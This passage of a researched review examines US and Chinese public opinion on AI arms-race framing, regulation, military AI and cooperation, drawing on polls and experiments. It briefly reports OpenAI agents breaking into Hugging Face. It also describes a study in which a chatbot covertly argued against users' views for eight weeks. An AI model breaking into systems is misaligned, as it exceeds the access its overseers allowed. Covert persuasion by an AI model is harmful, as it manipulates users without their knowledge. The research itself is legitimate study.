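In the same poll, respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails, although the ban's wording was almost identical in the two questions. Support for a ban on local data centres fell less, from 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules to 38% when it was data centres with guardrails.

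A person whose first choice is guardrails, second choice a ban and last choice no regulation would give exactly these answers without changing their mind. But the public will look keen on a ban if campaigners report only the 63%, and hostile to one if opponents report only the 21%.

Trade-off questions about China often favor caution, because "careful" is the moderate option and few people describe themselves as careless. Fox asked respondents to choose between careful and rapid development, and the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll asked them to choose between careful development and development "as fast as possible". Caution would probably do worse if the choice were between halting AI and staying ahead of China, since only 30% in the Quinnipiac poll chose to stop when they could choose to slow down instead. A fairer question would also offer something like the current pace, which 27% in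 the AP-NORC poll said was about right.

Asking about each policy separately doesn't solve the problem. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute, nearly three quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause. More than a third must have supported both, though a pause would stop the development to be regulated. They may have wanted a pause now and regulated development later, or agreed with whatever sounded safe.

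### Slowing down is not the same as cooperating

Nearly all of these polls ask about domestic restraint. They don't show whether someone who accepts stricter American rules even if China takes the lead also wants a treaty that restrains both countries, although acting alone is in some ways a bigger sacrifice.

The AI Policy Institute came closer in 2026 when it asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, as governments do for aviation. The question included arguments for and against, among them the objection that "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Overall, 55% were in favour and 26% were opposed, with support at 55% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans. However, the argument in favour referred to coordination with allies, so the result doesn't show support for an agreement with China.

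Distrust of China would make it harder to win public support for such an agreement. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. Yet half of the sample wanted limits in the United States after hearing about the Chinese threat, so at least 24% both distrusted the Party on this and supported US limits. Bryson Gillette's respondents were more comfortable with international bodies in principle, ranking international scientific organisations among the top choices to decide whether and how companies develop advanced AI.

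### What a sponsor can and can't explain

The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both want more caution, and their polls found strong support for it. That is a reason to read their wording closely but not to dismiss their results, because sponsors without that interest also found more support for caution. The most persuasive example is America's New Majority Project, because its result would not have suited a sponsor hoping to show that voters want to race. It advised readers that the Chinese threat can "soften support for restrictions on AI development" but admitted that rapid development remained a minority position.

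Sponsors with a stake in the result can also choose comparisons that favour their side. The Human Artistry Campaign is a coalition of creative organisations, many of whose members fear for their work. Its March 2026 poll found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that America should lead China in technology, according to Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. Respondents answered about each separately, so the poll doesn't show which they would choose if they had to give one up. Balara (2026) reported that Fox News voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, but innovation isn't the same as a lead over China.

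How a poll recruits respondents may affect its results as much as who sponsors it. AP-NORC and Pew draw on panels that they recruit to represent the whole adult population, while the AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels and weighted their responses afterwards. In the institute's poll, 41% of voters under 35 and 73% of those 65 or older were more concerned than excited about AI, but AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more likely than people over 60 to be concerned about the pace of AI. The questions differed, so young people may be excited about AI and also want it to slow down. But the contrast could also come from who joined the panels.

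### Why a difference between polls isn't a treatment effect

Sampling error can't explain the biggest gaps. Among people who picked a side, about 80% chose the cautious option in the Fox poll and 57% did in Napolitan's. With samples of this size, the standard error of that difference is a little over 2 percentage points, so chance would almost never produce a 23-point gap.

Chance alone doesn't explain why the two polls got different answers, but comparing them can't identify the cause. Fox interviewed people mostly by telephone in December, while Napolitan surveyed people online in March. Napolitan's question also mentioned government regulation, put China in a different part of the question and offered an "unsure" answer, which 23% chose. Any of these differences could have contributed. More polls of the same kind wouldn't help much, because they would also differ in date, sample and wording.

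Asking the same people twice removes the differences in date and sample. It shows at least that some opinions are weakly held. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, at least 16% of respondents dropped their support for limits within a single survey. This method can't show how they would have answered if the pollster had raised China from the start, or whether being asked again would by itself have changed some answers.

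The remedy is cheap. Change Research could have randomly divided its 2,702 voters in half, asked one half about stricter rules with the warning about China and asked the other half without it. With 1,351 people in each group and opinion evenly split, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about

$$2.8 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{1351}} \approx 0.054$$

or 5 percentage points. That is well below the 16-point fall that America's New Majority Project recorded. A slightly larger survey could add a third version that presents beating China as a reason for speed instead of a Chinese lead as the cost of caution, and so test whether that difference explains why the Fox and Napolitan results are so far apart.

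## Evidence from China and other countries

Almost all the experiments described so far had only American participants, but a message that barely affects Americans could still alarm people in China. A treaty also needs at least some public tolerance in every country that signs it. No published experiment seems to have tested an AI arms-race message on Chinese citizens, but researchers have studied related questions there about military AI, rules for AI, trade and arms build-ups in general.

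### Who supports military AI

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The polling firm Ipsos collected the answers online between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely):

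- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications
- identifying potential targets for air strikes
- suggesting ways to attack during combat
- detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention

The last use was the least popular in every country, but its average was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. The table shows average answers, all on scales from 1 to 7, in four of the nine countries.

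| | China | Taiwan | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for all six uses | 5.39 | 5.30 | 4.83 | 4.88 |
| Support for destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.98 | 5.06 | 4.15 | 4.31 |
| AI benefits society | 5.24 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| AI is risky | 4.56 | 5.12 | 4.91 | 5.30 |
| Military force can be justified (hawkishness) | 5.27 | 4.30 | 4.02 | 4.89 |
| Confidence in international rules and cooperation | 5.66 | 5.14 | 4.91 | 5.09 |
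| Trust in the United States to behave responsibly | 3.22 | 4.02 | 2.61 | 4.64 |
| Trust in China to behave responsibly | 6.17 | 2.85 | 2.59 | 2.90 |

Chinese respondents had the highest average scores of the nine countries for both hawkishness and confidence in international rules. Many Americans similarly support both military investment and cooperation. The Chinese scores may partly reflect a habit of choosing high numbers.

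Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, so nationality is a poor predictor of someone's opinion. The belief that AI benefits society was a much better predictor. Each additional point on the scale measuring this belief was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness.

Views of particular foreign powers were less closely linked to support for military AI than talk of a race might suggest. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were somewhat more supportive, but support differed by only about 0.2 to 0.3 points between the lowest and highest possible levels of trust. In the United States and the United Kingdom, people who trusted the United States were more supportive. Trust in China had no clear link with support anywhere, even in the United States or Taiwan. Jungherr and colleagues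 hadn't planned this country-by-country analysis in advance.

The result for China is some evidence against the idea that distrust of Beijing drives American support for military AI. Americans varied widely in how much they trusted China, so a strong link would probably have appeared. But the analysis compares people who are equally hawkish, and distrust of China may be partly what makes people hawkish, so the comparison could hide some of its effect. Having a general opinion of China is also different from hearing that a rival is building AI weapons, and hearing that did raise Americans' support for such weapons.

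### Why fear of AI may go with support for military AI

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who thought AI was riskier were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Each additional point on the risk scale, which covered job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence, was associated with about 0.1 points more support.

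They suggest that some people may reason, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did, that their own country needs a technology this dangerous if its adversaries are building it. If so, warnings about AI could encourage a race. But the link should then be strongest in places that face a threatening neighbour, such as Finland and Taiwan. It was fairly similar across countries, which is slight evidence against this explanation.

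Another possibility is that the risk questions partly measure how important people think AI is. Someone who expects AI to change everything may see large dangers and large military advantages. People who know more about AI may also be more aware of both.

Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. They would report high risk and high support for military AI even if the two opinions were unrelated. Two other results from the same survey fit this explanation. People with more confidence in the international order were also more supportive of military AI, again by about 0.1 points for each point on the scale, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to see less need for it. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons even had a very small positive link with support for the non-lethal uses. The statistical model accounts for several sets of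 similarly worded questions at once, so it should remove some of the effect of this habit, but probably not all of it.

The 0.1 figure also comes from comparing people who see equal benefits in AI and are equally hawkish, so it doesn't mean that the most worried people support military AI most. Chinese respondents, for example, had the lowest average risk score of the nine countries and the highest average support.

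Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment is better evidence of a warning's effect because they assigned the warning at random. Their article about the risk of war lowered American support for military investment, though it attributed the risk to the race rather than to the technology. To test the security explanation directly, researchers could tell half of a sample that adversaries are building military AI, then warn a random half of each group about AI's dangers. If Jungherr and colleagues' suggestion is right, the warning should raise support for military AI mainly among people told about the adversaries.

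### Whether the enemy matters

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment on support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied what people read about targeting risks, such as misidentifying a target, and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the risk information. The type of opponent had no significant effect.

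This null result makes it less likely that American experiments inflated approval by describing strikes on terrorists. A small difference could still have gone undetected, especially within a single country, where the comparison groups are smaller.

Both opponents in the experiment were enemies, and the experiment didn't vary whether the enemy had autonomous weapons of its own, so it doesn't show that people outside the United States ignore rivals. The American finding about rival information still needs to be tested in China, where the rival would presumably be the United States.

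Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall than those in the other three countries. An older poll suggests caution in interpreting such gaps. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), 32% of Chinese respondents supported using these weapons in war, compared with 24% of Americans. But Chinese respondents were also more likely to oppose them, by 60% to 52%, because far fewer of them took no side. Among those who took a side, support was almost the same, at 35% in China and 32% in the United States.

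### National or international rules

Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese citizens preferred national to international rules for AI, while Americans had no clear preference. People in the other five countries surveyed (Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom) preferred international rules. In the December 2025 study, each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

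For AI in warfare, where a race would be most dangerous, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules and Americans again had no preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research finding that public preferences on trade and the environment follow a country's competitive position. On that view, citizens of the two leading AI powers have more to lose from sharing control. This explanation is plausible, but two countries are too few to establish it, and China and the United States differ from the other five in many other ways.

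People who chose national rules didn't necessarily want to race, since national rules can be strict. Proposals for international safety rules made by governments were also fairly popular in China. Those proposals didn't specify which countries would take part, so supporting them didn't necessarily mean supporting an agreement with the rival. Some people may have pictured the United Nations and others a group of allies.

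None of the proposals described what other countries would do, which is the biggest gap in what they can show about support for racing. A Chinese respondent who chose national rules might dislike foreign interference, want to protect Chinese companies or expect the United States to cheat. Only the last reason would weaken if the United States credibly bound itself first. A fourth feature, such as whether the other leading AI power has adopted the same rule, would show how many people would accept limits only if their rival did too. Katzke and Futerman's idea of a trust dilemma predicts that this condition should matter a great deal.

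An earlier survey of Chinese students found more support for working with the United States. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities, for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). About 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed.

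The students weren't especially afraid of AI. Eighty percent thought it would do more good than harm, and only 17% were worried that it could threaten the human race. So at least 43% disagreed that AI would be safe without cooperation but weren't worried about human extinction. Campaigners for cooperation may not need to persuade Chinese audiences that AI could kill everyone. However, the cooperation question measured what students expected rather than what they wanted, and students who thought AI would be unsafe even with cooperation should also have disagreed.

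About 85% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, but only 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. In American polls in 2023, between 51% and 61% favoured a pause. Corvino and Li also cite a Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, in which 27% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, while 91% wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for large models used in social services.

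The student survey and Lundgren and Tallberg's results don't necessarily conflict. The students were an elite group answering a question about safety, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg asked a broader sample to choose who should make the rules. A person can believe that the US and Chinese governments need to talk and still want China to make the rules for its own AI.

### Rising and declining powers

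Americans usually hear in arms-race messages that China is catching up. This is presumably better news to people in China, so it may affect support for cooperation differently in each country. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2024), in *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation*, studied this with parallel survey experiments on trade in the two countries. They reasoned that a rising power gains influence over the rules of trade and can use it to benefit its own citizens, so people there should support freer trade between the two countries more than people in the declining power do. The results supported this.

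If AI works the same way, telling both publics that China is about to overtake the United States would reduce interest in joint projects more among Americans than among Chinese people. That would hurt cooperation even if the message made neither public more eager to race, because an agreement needs both sides.

Limits on AI could have the opposite effect. A trade deal lets a rising country keep rising, whereas a cap on the most powerful AI systems could keep it in second place. The leading country might then favor the agreement and the challenger resent it. Chinese respondents' preference for national AI rules is consistent with this explanation, but also with several others. Testing it would require an experiment that offers people a specific agreement and varies which country is ahead when it takes effect.

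### Seeing your own side as the rival sees it

A security dilemma arises when one country arms for defence and its rival, taking this as preparation for attack, arms in response. The first country knows that its own intentions were defensive, so it sees the response as unprovoked aggression and arms further. This can happen even when neither side wants a conflict, because each misjudges how it looks to the other.

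Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, used an experiment to test whether ordinary people in China and the United States think in the way the security dilemma describes. They found evidence of this in both countries, especially China. The experiment wasn't about AI, but it suggests that an American programme meant to keep a defensive lead in AI could alarm the Chinese public more than Americans would expect.

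Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that asking people to imagine the rival's point of view changed the policies they wanted, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. Perhaps people who imagine how Beijing sees American weapons conclude that Beijing will arm, and want to arm first. Or they may imagine hostile intentions and become more afraid. Abbe (2026), in a monograph that reviews behavioural research on American and Chinese judgement, also warns of risks in treating empathy as a cure for misperception.

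The evidence is more encouraging for treaties. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* describes experiments in which nearly 5,000 Americans considered whether the United States should ratify an international agreement on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Some first had to consider the perspective of China's or India's leader. The post argues that empathy with other countries increases support for agreements by giving people more to consider, but that party loyalty weakens this effect.

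These results may differ because people who consider how a rival sees a proposed agreement think about what both sides would gain, while people who consider how it sees a military build-up think about fear. If so, campaigners might do better by explaining Chinese views of an inspection scheme than by explaining Chinese anxiety about American AI, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

### The limits of asking in China

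Chinese respondents may not feel free to disagree with their government. Corvino and Li treated the answers as anonymous, but students had to submit their ID for WeChat, a messaging and payment app, to be paid. Most of the questions weren't political, but on the two topics that were, regulation and cooperation with the United States, the majority agreed with the government's position. The students may have meant what they said, since many Americans also want AI regulation, but the survey results can't show whether they agreed sincerely or out of caution.

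Translation and political context can also change what a survey question means. Corvino and Li couldn't translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used a Chinese phrase meaning "frontier AI". The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a question about "AI safety" could make respondents think of either an accident that threatens everyone or a foreign attack. That would blur the line between the shared-danger and national-security frames. Some of Jungherr and colleagues' questions asked whether AI would help political parties communicate with voters or manipulate them, which must mean something different in a one-party state.

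Comparing averages between countries is risky for other reasons too. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did. They attributed this to how people use rating scales, so they relied on choices between two proposals. In the nine-country survey, only 7% of Chinese respondents said they couldn't assess any of the six military uses, compared with 29% in France. Jungherr and colleagues also relaxed their sampling quotas slightly in China and Taiwan to finish on time, and advise treating the national averages as approximate.

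Experiments are less vulnerable to some of these problems. If caution raises everyone's answers by half a point, the difference between the treatment and control groups is still correct. The similar response to risk information in four countries is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that Chinese people are the most supportive of autonomous weapons. But the comparison can mislead when the message itself makes people more cautious. A text that calls China's AI programme dangerous may lead Chinese readers to defend the programme whatever they privately think, and researchers would mistake their caution for a change in opinion.

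A list experiment could help. Researchers give one group four harmless statements and another group the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should limit its most powerful AI even if the United States does not." Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their answer to the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Testing whether an arms-race message changes that share would require four groups. These groups would have to be much larger than in an ordinary survey experiment because each person's count also depends on the harmless statements.

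## Whether framing effects survive real political debate

Most participants in the experiments described so far read a short text and answered questions about it within minutes. Voters hear many messages about AI, often from politicians they already like or dislike, and may not think about the subject again for weeks. In the slowdown debate of September 2026, they could hear company leaders and Trump argue opposite sides. Political scientists have studied how much these differences matter, mostly on other subjects. Their results suggest that most AI framing effects would be smaller in ordinary life, and that experiments can miss the effect of talk of an AI race that people have heard for years.

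### Opposing messages

*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) is the best-known work on how people respond to opposing frames. Participants read arguments about a plan to limit a city's growth, such as that it would preserve open space or make housing more expensive. A strong argument moved opinion when people read it alone, but people who read equally strong arguments on both sides ended up with opinions close to those of people who had read none. Weak arguments did little against strong ones, even when repeated.

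In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman presented competing arguments at different times. The most recent argument tended to have more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A poll taken the day after a major speech about China may therefore measure an effect that the next speech on AI safety will erase.

Real audiences can also avoid arguments, whereas participants in most framing studies read whatever they are given. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) reports an experiment on health care policy in which people chose their own information. They held on to the first frame they met and rejected later ones, so the results differed dramatically from those of earlier studies that tracked opinion over time. If opinion on AI forms this way, a good reply to the race framing may come too late for people who heard that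 framing first.

An experiment that tests a single unanswered message usually overstates the effect that message would have in a debate. The overstatement is smaller than usual for the war-risk article in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment, because all participants had first read that an arms race was beginning. But no participant read full arguments both for and against racing.

Race messages and danger messages might not cancel out, though. Chong and Druckman measured support for one policy, which one argument pushed up and the other pushed down. Support for racing and support for cooperation are nearly unrelated, so a race message could raise the first, a danger message could raise the second, and people who heard both messages might want more racing and more cooperation. Four groups would be enough to test this: one that reads a race argument, one a danger argument, one both and one neither.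 No AI study seems to have run this test.

### Who delivers the message

A warning about China might persuade only people who trust the politician giving it. Yeung and Xu, in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, tested this in September 2023 on 3,335 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Three groups read a warning that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the Cold War, and that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its companies. The text attributed the warning to the Biden administration for one group, the Trump administration for another and nonpartisan experts for the third. A control group read nothing.

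The warning raised support for assertive policies regardless of who gave it. Yeung and Xu asked about military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, less trade with China and financial support for American companies in strategic industries. All 24 estimated effects, one for each combination of policy, speaker and party, were above zero. One strong Democrat wrote of the Trump version, "I do find this report credible."

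Democrats' and Republicans' reactions could still have differed moderately despite the "parallel" shift. The difference between their reactions had a standard error of about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a point or more. Trump's name may have widened the party gap on military spending by 0.20 points (p = 0.07), and Biden's narrowed the gap on scientific exchange by 0.24 points (p = 0.03).

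These results also bear on cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe gave joint laboratory work as an example of cooperation, and limiting scientific exchange with China is close to the opposite. The AI experiments found no clear fall in support for cooperation after messages about a rival. A broader warning about China's army, spies and trade policy may reduce that support more than a message about AI alone. The treatment was also stronger than most, since people who read the warning then had to write down what they thought of it.

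An earlier experiment had suggested that the speaker's party matters more. In 2019 the political scientist Rachel Myrick gave Americans a similar summary of US intelligence findings, from either nonpartisan experts or the Trump administration. According to Yeung and Xu, her 2021 article reports that the Trump version made Democrats more assertive towards China but had a much larger effect on Republicans, so the parties moved further apart. Yeung and Xu call this evidence suggestive. They say the 2023 result differed because both parties by then saw China as more of a threat than in 2019, so a warning from the other party no longer sounded partisan.

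A third experiment used weaker party labels and got a less clear result. Bin Oslan (2025), in *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, surveyed 3,281 US adults in October 2023. All read a warning about China from a think tank described as nonpartisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning. They then answered six questions on restricting civil liberties, such as banning social media platforms in the interest of national security. Bin Oslan expected people to give up more liberty when the warning came from their own side.

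The Democratic label lowered Republicans' support for banning platforms by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale and left Democrats' support almost unchanged, as predicted. But the Republican label also lowered Republicans' support for letting the president ignore the Supreme Court, perhaps because any mention of party reminded them that Biden was president. Of the 12 tests of whether a label affected the two parties differently, three were significant at the 5% level, and none would be after a Bonferroni correction. Everyone read about the threat, so the experiment can't show whether the threat itself made people more willing to restrict liberties.

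None of the AI experiments described so far seems to have varied the speaker's party. Results from messages with an unnamed or neutral speaker may understate how much the same message would persuade a politician's supporters if that politician adopted it, and overstate how much it would persuade the politician's opponents. How much this matters depends on whether AI is more like the China threat in 2023 or in 2019. Democrats and Republicans largely agree that China is a threat, but they agree less about whether AI is moving too fast, and Trump has taken a side on that question. So a politician of either party could probably warn about Chinese AI and be believed, but the argument "China is ahead, so we must not regulate" may persuade mainly Trump's own supporters.

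### How long an effect lasts

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, measured how quickly persuasion fades. They randomly assigned 3,571 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to read one of five real opinion pieces or nothing. The pieces argued for libertarian positions on subjects such as a flat tax, health care for veterans and Wall Street. The researchers asked participants about all five subjects immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days.

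The immediate effects were large, averaging 0.52 standard deviations, according to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. About half of the effect remained after 10 days. It hardly changed between day 10 and day 30, although Coppock and colleagues had expected it to keep shrinking.

They suggest that reading an opinion piece briefly brings certain considerations to mind and also gives people information, which they keep. They would therefore expect a text that only frames an issue to have a short-lived effect.

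If they are right, probably less than half of the effect of most AI frames would last. If the 0.17-point effect of Zhang and Dafoe's war-risk article faded like the effect of an opinion piece, about 0.08 points would remain after 10 days, and less if the article worked mainly by making the danger vivid. The effect of news that another country is building autonomous weapons might last longer because the news is a fact, but only among people who didn't already know or assume it. None of the AI experiments seems to have included a follow-up survey weeks later, so all of their results probably overstate the lasting effect of one message.

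Coppock and colleagues also gave four of the opinion pieces to 2,181 people they call elites, including journalists, think-tank scholars, congressional staff and financial professionals. The average immediate effect on this group was 0.28 standard deviations, about half the 0.58 that the same four pieces had on the Mechanical Turk sample. The gap came mostly from the pieces on the flat tax and veterans, while the Wall Street piece moved both groups by similar amounts. More than 32,000 people were invited to the elite sample, and the small minority who agreed to take part may be unusually open to opinion pieces.

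Even a lasting effect on readers may barely change public opinion. Coppock and colleagues estimate that about 0.2% of American adults read a very successful opinion piece. If it changed the minds of a tenth of them, national opinion would shift by 0.02 percentage points.

### Messages in the middle of ordinary life

In a field experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) compared a message that people could hardly miss with one that they met in passing. They built an AI chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups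 had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

In an earlier test of the same kind of hidden instruction, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The table includes that test, which measured opinion twice.

| Message | When opinion was measured | Effect in standard deviations |
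|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | End of the eight weeks | 0.034 |
| One open conversation | Immediately afterwards | 0.36 |
| Paid discussion of social media | First measurement | 0.168 |
| Paid discussion of social media | Three weeks later | 0.101 |

The open conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, while the covert campaign moved it by 1 point.

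In the covert group, chatbots raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But low exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert and open conversations. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the argument at least once because of the experiment was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the argument heard it more often but were no more persuaded.

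Length may account for some of the rest. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation and 212 in the open one. Timing probably accounts for some too, because the open conversation came immediately before the questions, while people in the covert group might have last seen the argument weeks earlier. About 60% of the social media effect remained after three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would fall to about 0.2 standard deviations, still six times the effect of the covert campaign.

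A short vignette in a survey experiment is closer to the open conversation than to the covert campaign, because people read it with few distractions just before answering. It therefore shows what a message can do once somebody pays attention to it. To estimate its effect on a whole population, multiply by the share of people it reaches and the share of the effect that lasts:

$$\text{effect on the population} \approx r \times k \times d$$

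Here *d* is the effect in the experiment, *k* is the share of that effect that remains later, and *r* is the share of people who receive the message. The war-risk article had a *d* of about 0.15 standard deviations. If half of that lasted and the article reached 60% of the public, the effect would be 0.045 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on the five-point scale. A study would need about 7,700 people in each group to detect an effect that small. The real effect may be even smaller, since this estimate assumes that everyone reached would read as attentively as a survey participant.

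But not every AI framing result should be divided by ten. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be subtle, whereas presidents and company leaders talk about an AI race openly and often, and the news repeats them. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of such constant, open repetition. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change, and they would expect smaller effects on a more partisan issue.

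### People who have already heard the message

An experiment measures the effect of one more message, which can be close to zero even if earlier messages had a large effect. Suppose that hearing about an AI race raises a person's support for racing by 0.3 standard deviations, but only the first time. If 80% of participants have already heard it, a race text can move only the other 20%, and the average treatment effect is

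$$(1 - 0.8) \times 0.3 = 0.06$$

standard deviations. A study would need more than 4,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. A smaller study would probably find nothing, and its authors might wrongly conclude that race talk doesn't matter.

In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, effectively everyone in the control group had been exposed to the race frame, because the text they read contained it. Exposure outside surveys is probably much more common now than it was in 2018, since most Americans in the 2025 Gallup survey already believed that a global AI competition was under way. A new experiment on the race frame could therefore easily find a smaller effect than one in 2018 would have, even if the frame had shaped opinion more in the meantime.

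Prior exposure therefore makes the race frame look weaker than it is. The same will apply to warnings of catastrophe as more people hear them. The headlines about extinction that raised concern in early 2024 might raise it less today.

But prior exposure can't explain every null result. Americans had heard a great deal about the China threat by 2023, yet Yeung and Xu's text still raised support for assertive policies, even though it did not significantly raise the share of people who saw China as a threat or how strongly they felt it. A familiar message can apparently influence which policies people support by reminding them of a danger they already believe in, although such an effect is also the most likely to fade.

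Since researchers can't easily find people who have never heard of an AI race, they could try to reverse the effect of hearing about it. Yeung and Xu propose testing whether politicians who play down the China threat make the public less hawkish. A similar AI experiment could give some people good evidence that the race is less close, or less decisive, than politicians claim. If their support for racing fell, that would suggest that belief in a close or decisive race had contributed to it, even if reading another paragraph about the race would not have changed their views.

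## What surveys of officials and security professionals show

American security professionals favour arms control for AI weapons by about six to one, but they split almost evenly on whether AI development in general should prioritise speed or safety. Both results come from a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute. IST did not test different framings, so the survey shows what these professionals already believe but not how a message would change their views. Older surveys cover foreign policy experts, local officials and state legislators, most of whom have no say over international AI policy.

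### Who answered the 2026 survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by IST, which invited 350 people found through its professional networks and participants' suggestions. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview. It had more than 70 questions, took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150.

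Eighty-seven percent of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of these, 47% had worked at the Defense Department, 36% at the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 17% for Congress. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, as saying that the group included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the survey, said her institute had found such people very difficult to reach.

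The respondents probably know far more about AI than most officials do. Ninety-three percent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. A general or congressional aide who rarely thinks about AI might answer quite differently. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also don't separate current officials from former ones, so the results can't show what current officials think.

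IST stopped collecting answers just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, so respondents might have been more cautious a month later.

### Is the risk higher than they would accept?

IST's leaders write in the foreword that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. This claim combines the answers to two questions, which the report paraphrases. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and said what level of catastrophic risk would be tolerable in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. They answered each question by choosing a range, such as 1% to under 5%.

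Only 56 people gave definite answers about both the actual risk and the acceptable risk. Of these, 45% chose a higher range for the actual risk, 16% chose the same range for both, and 39% chose a lower range for the actual risk. IST adds the first two groups to get its headline figure of 61%, or 34 people.

Some of the 16% may not belong in that total, because someone who puts the risk at 2% and would accept 4% is within their own limit but would choose the same range for both. Without the 16%, the figure is 45%, so the claim in a heading of the report's appendix that most experts put the risk above their threshold is wrong. The sample is also small. Even if the 56 had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval around 61% would run from about 48% to 74%.

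The question about acceptable risk is unusually relevant to racing because it was about how much risk to accept for AI leadership. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below 1%, while 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept a risk of 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicted that some officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, and a few security professionals evidently already tolerate a similar risk.

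But people who think the risk is above their limit don't necessarily want the United States to slow down. They may believe that China would build the same systems anyway, so the United States would lose the benefits of leadership and still face most of the danger. To learn what they want, IST would have had to ask how large the risk would be if the United States slowed down alone, and if China slowed down too.

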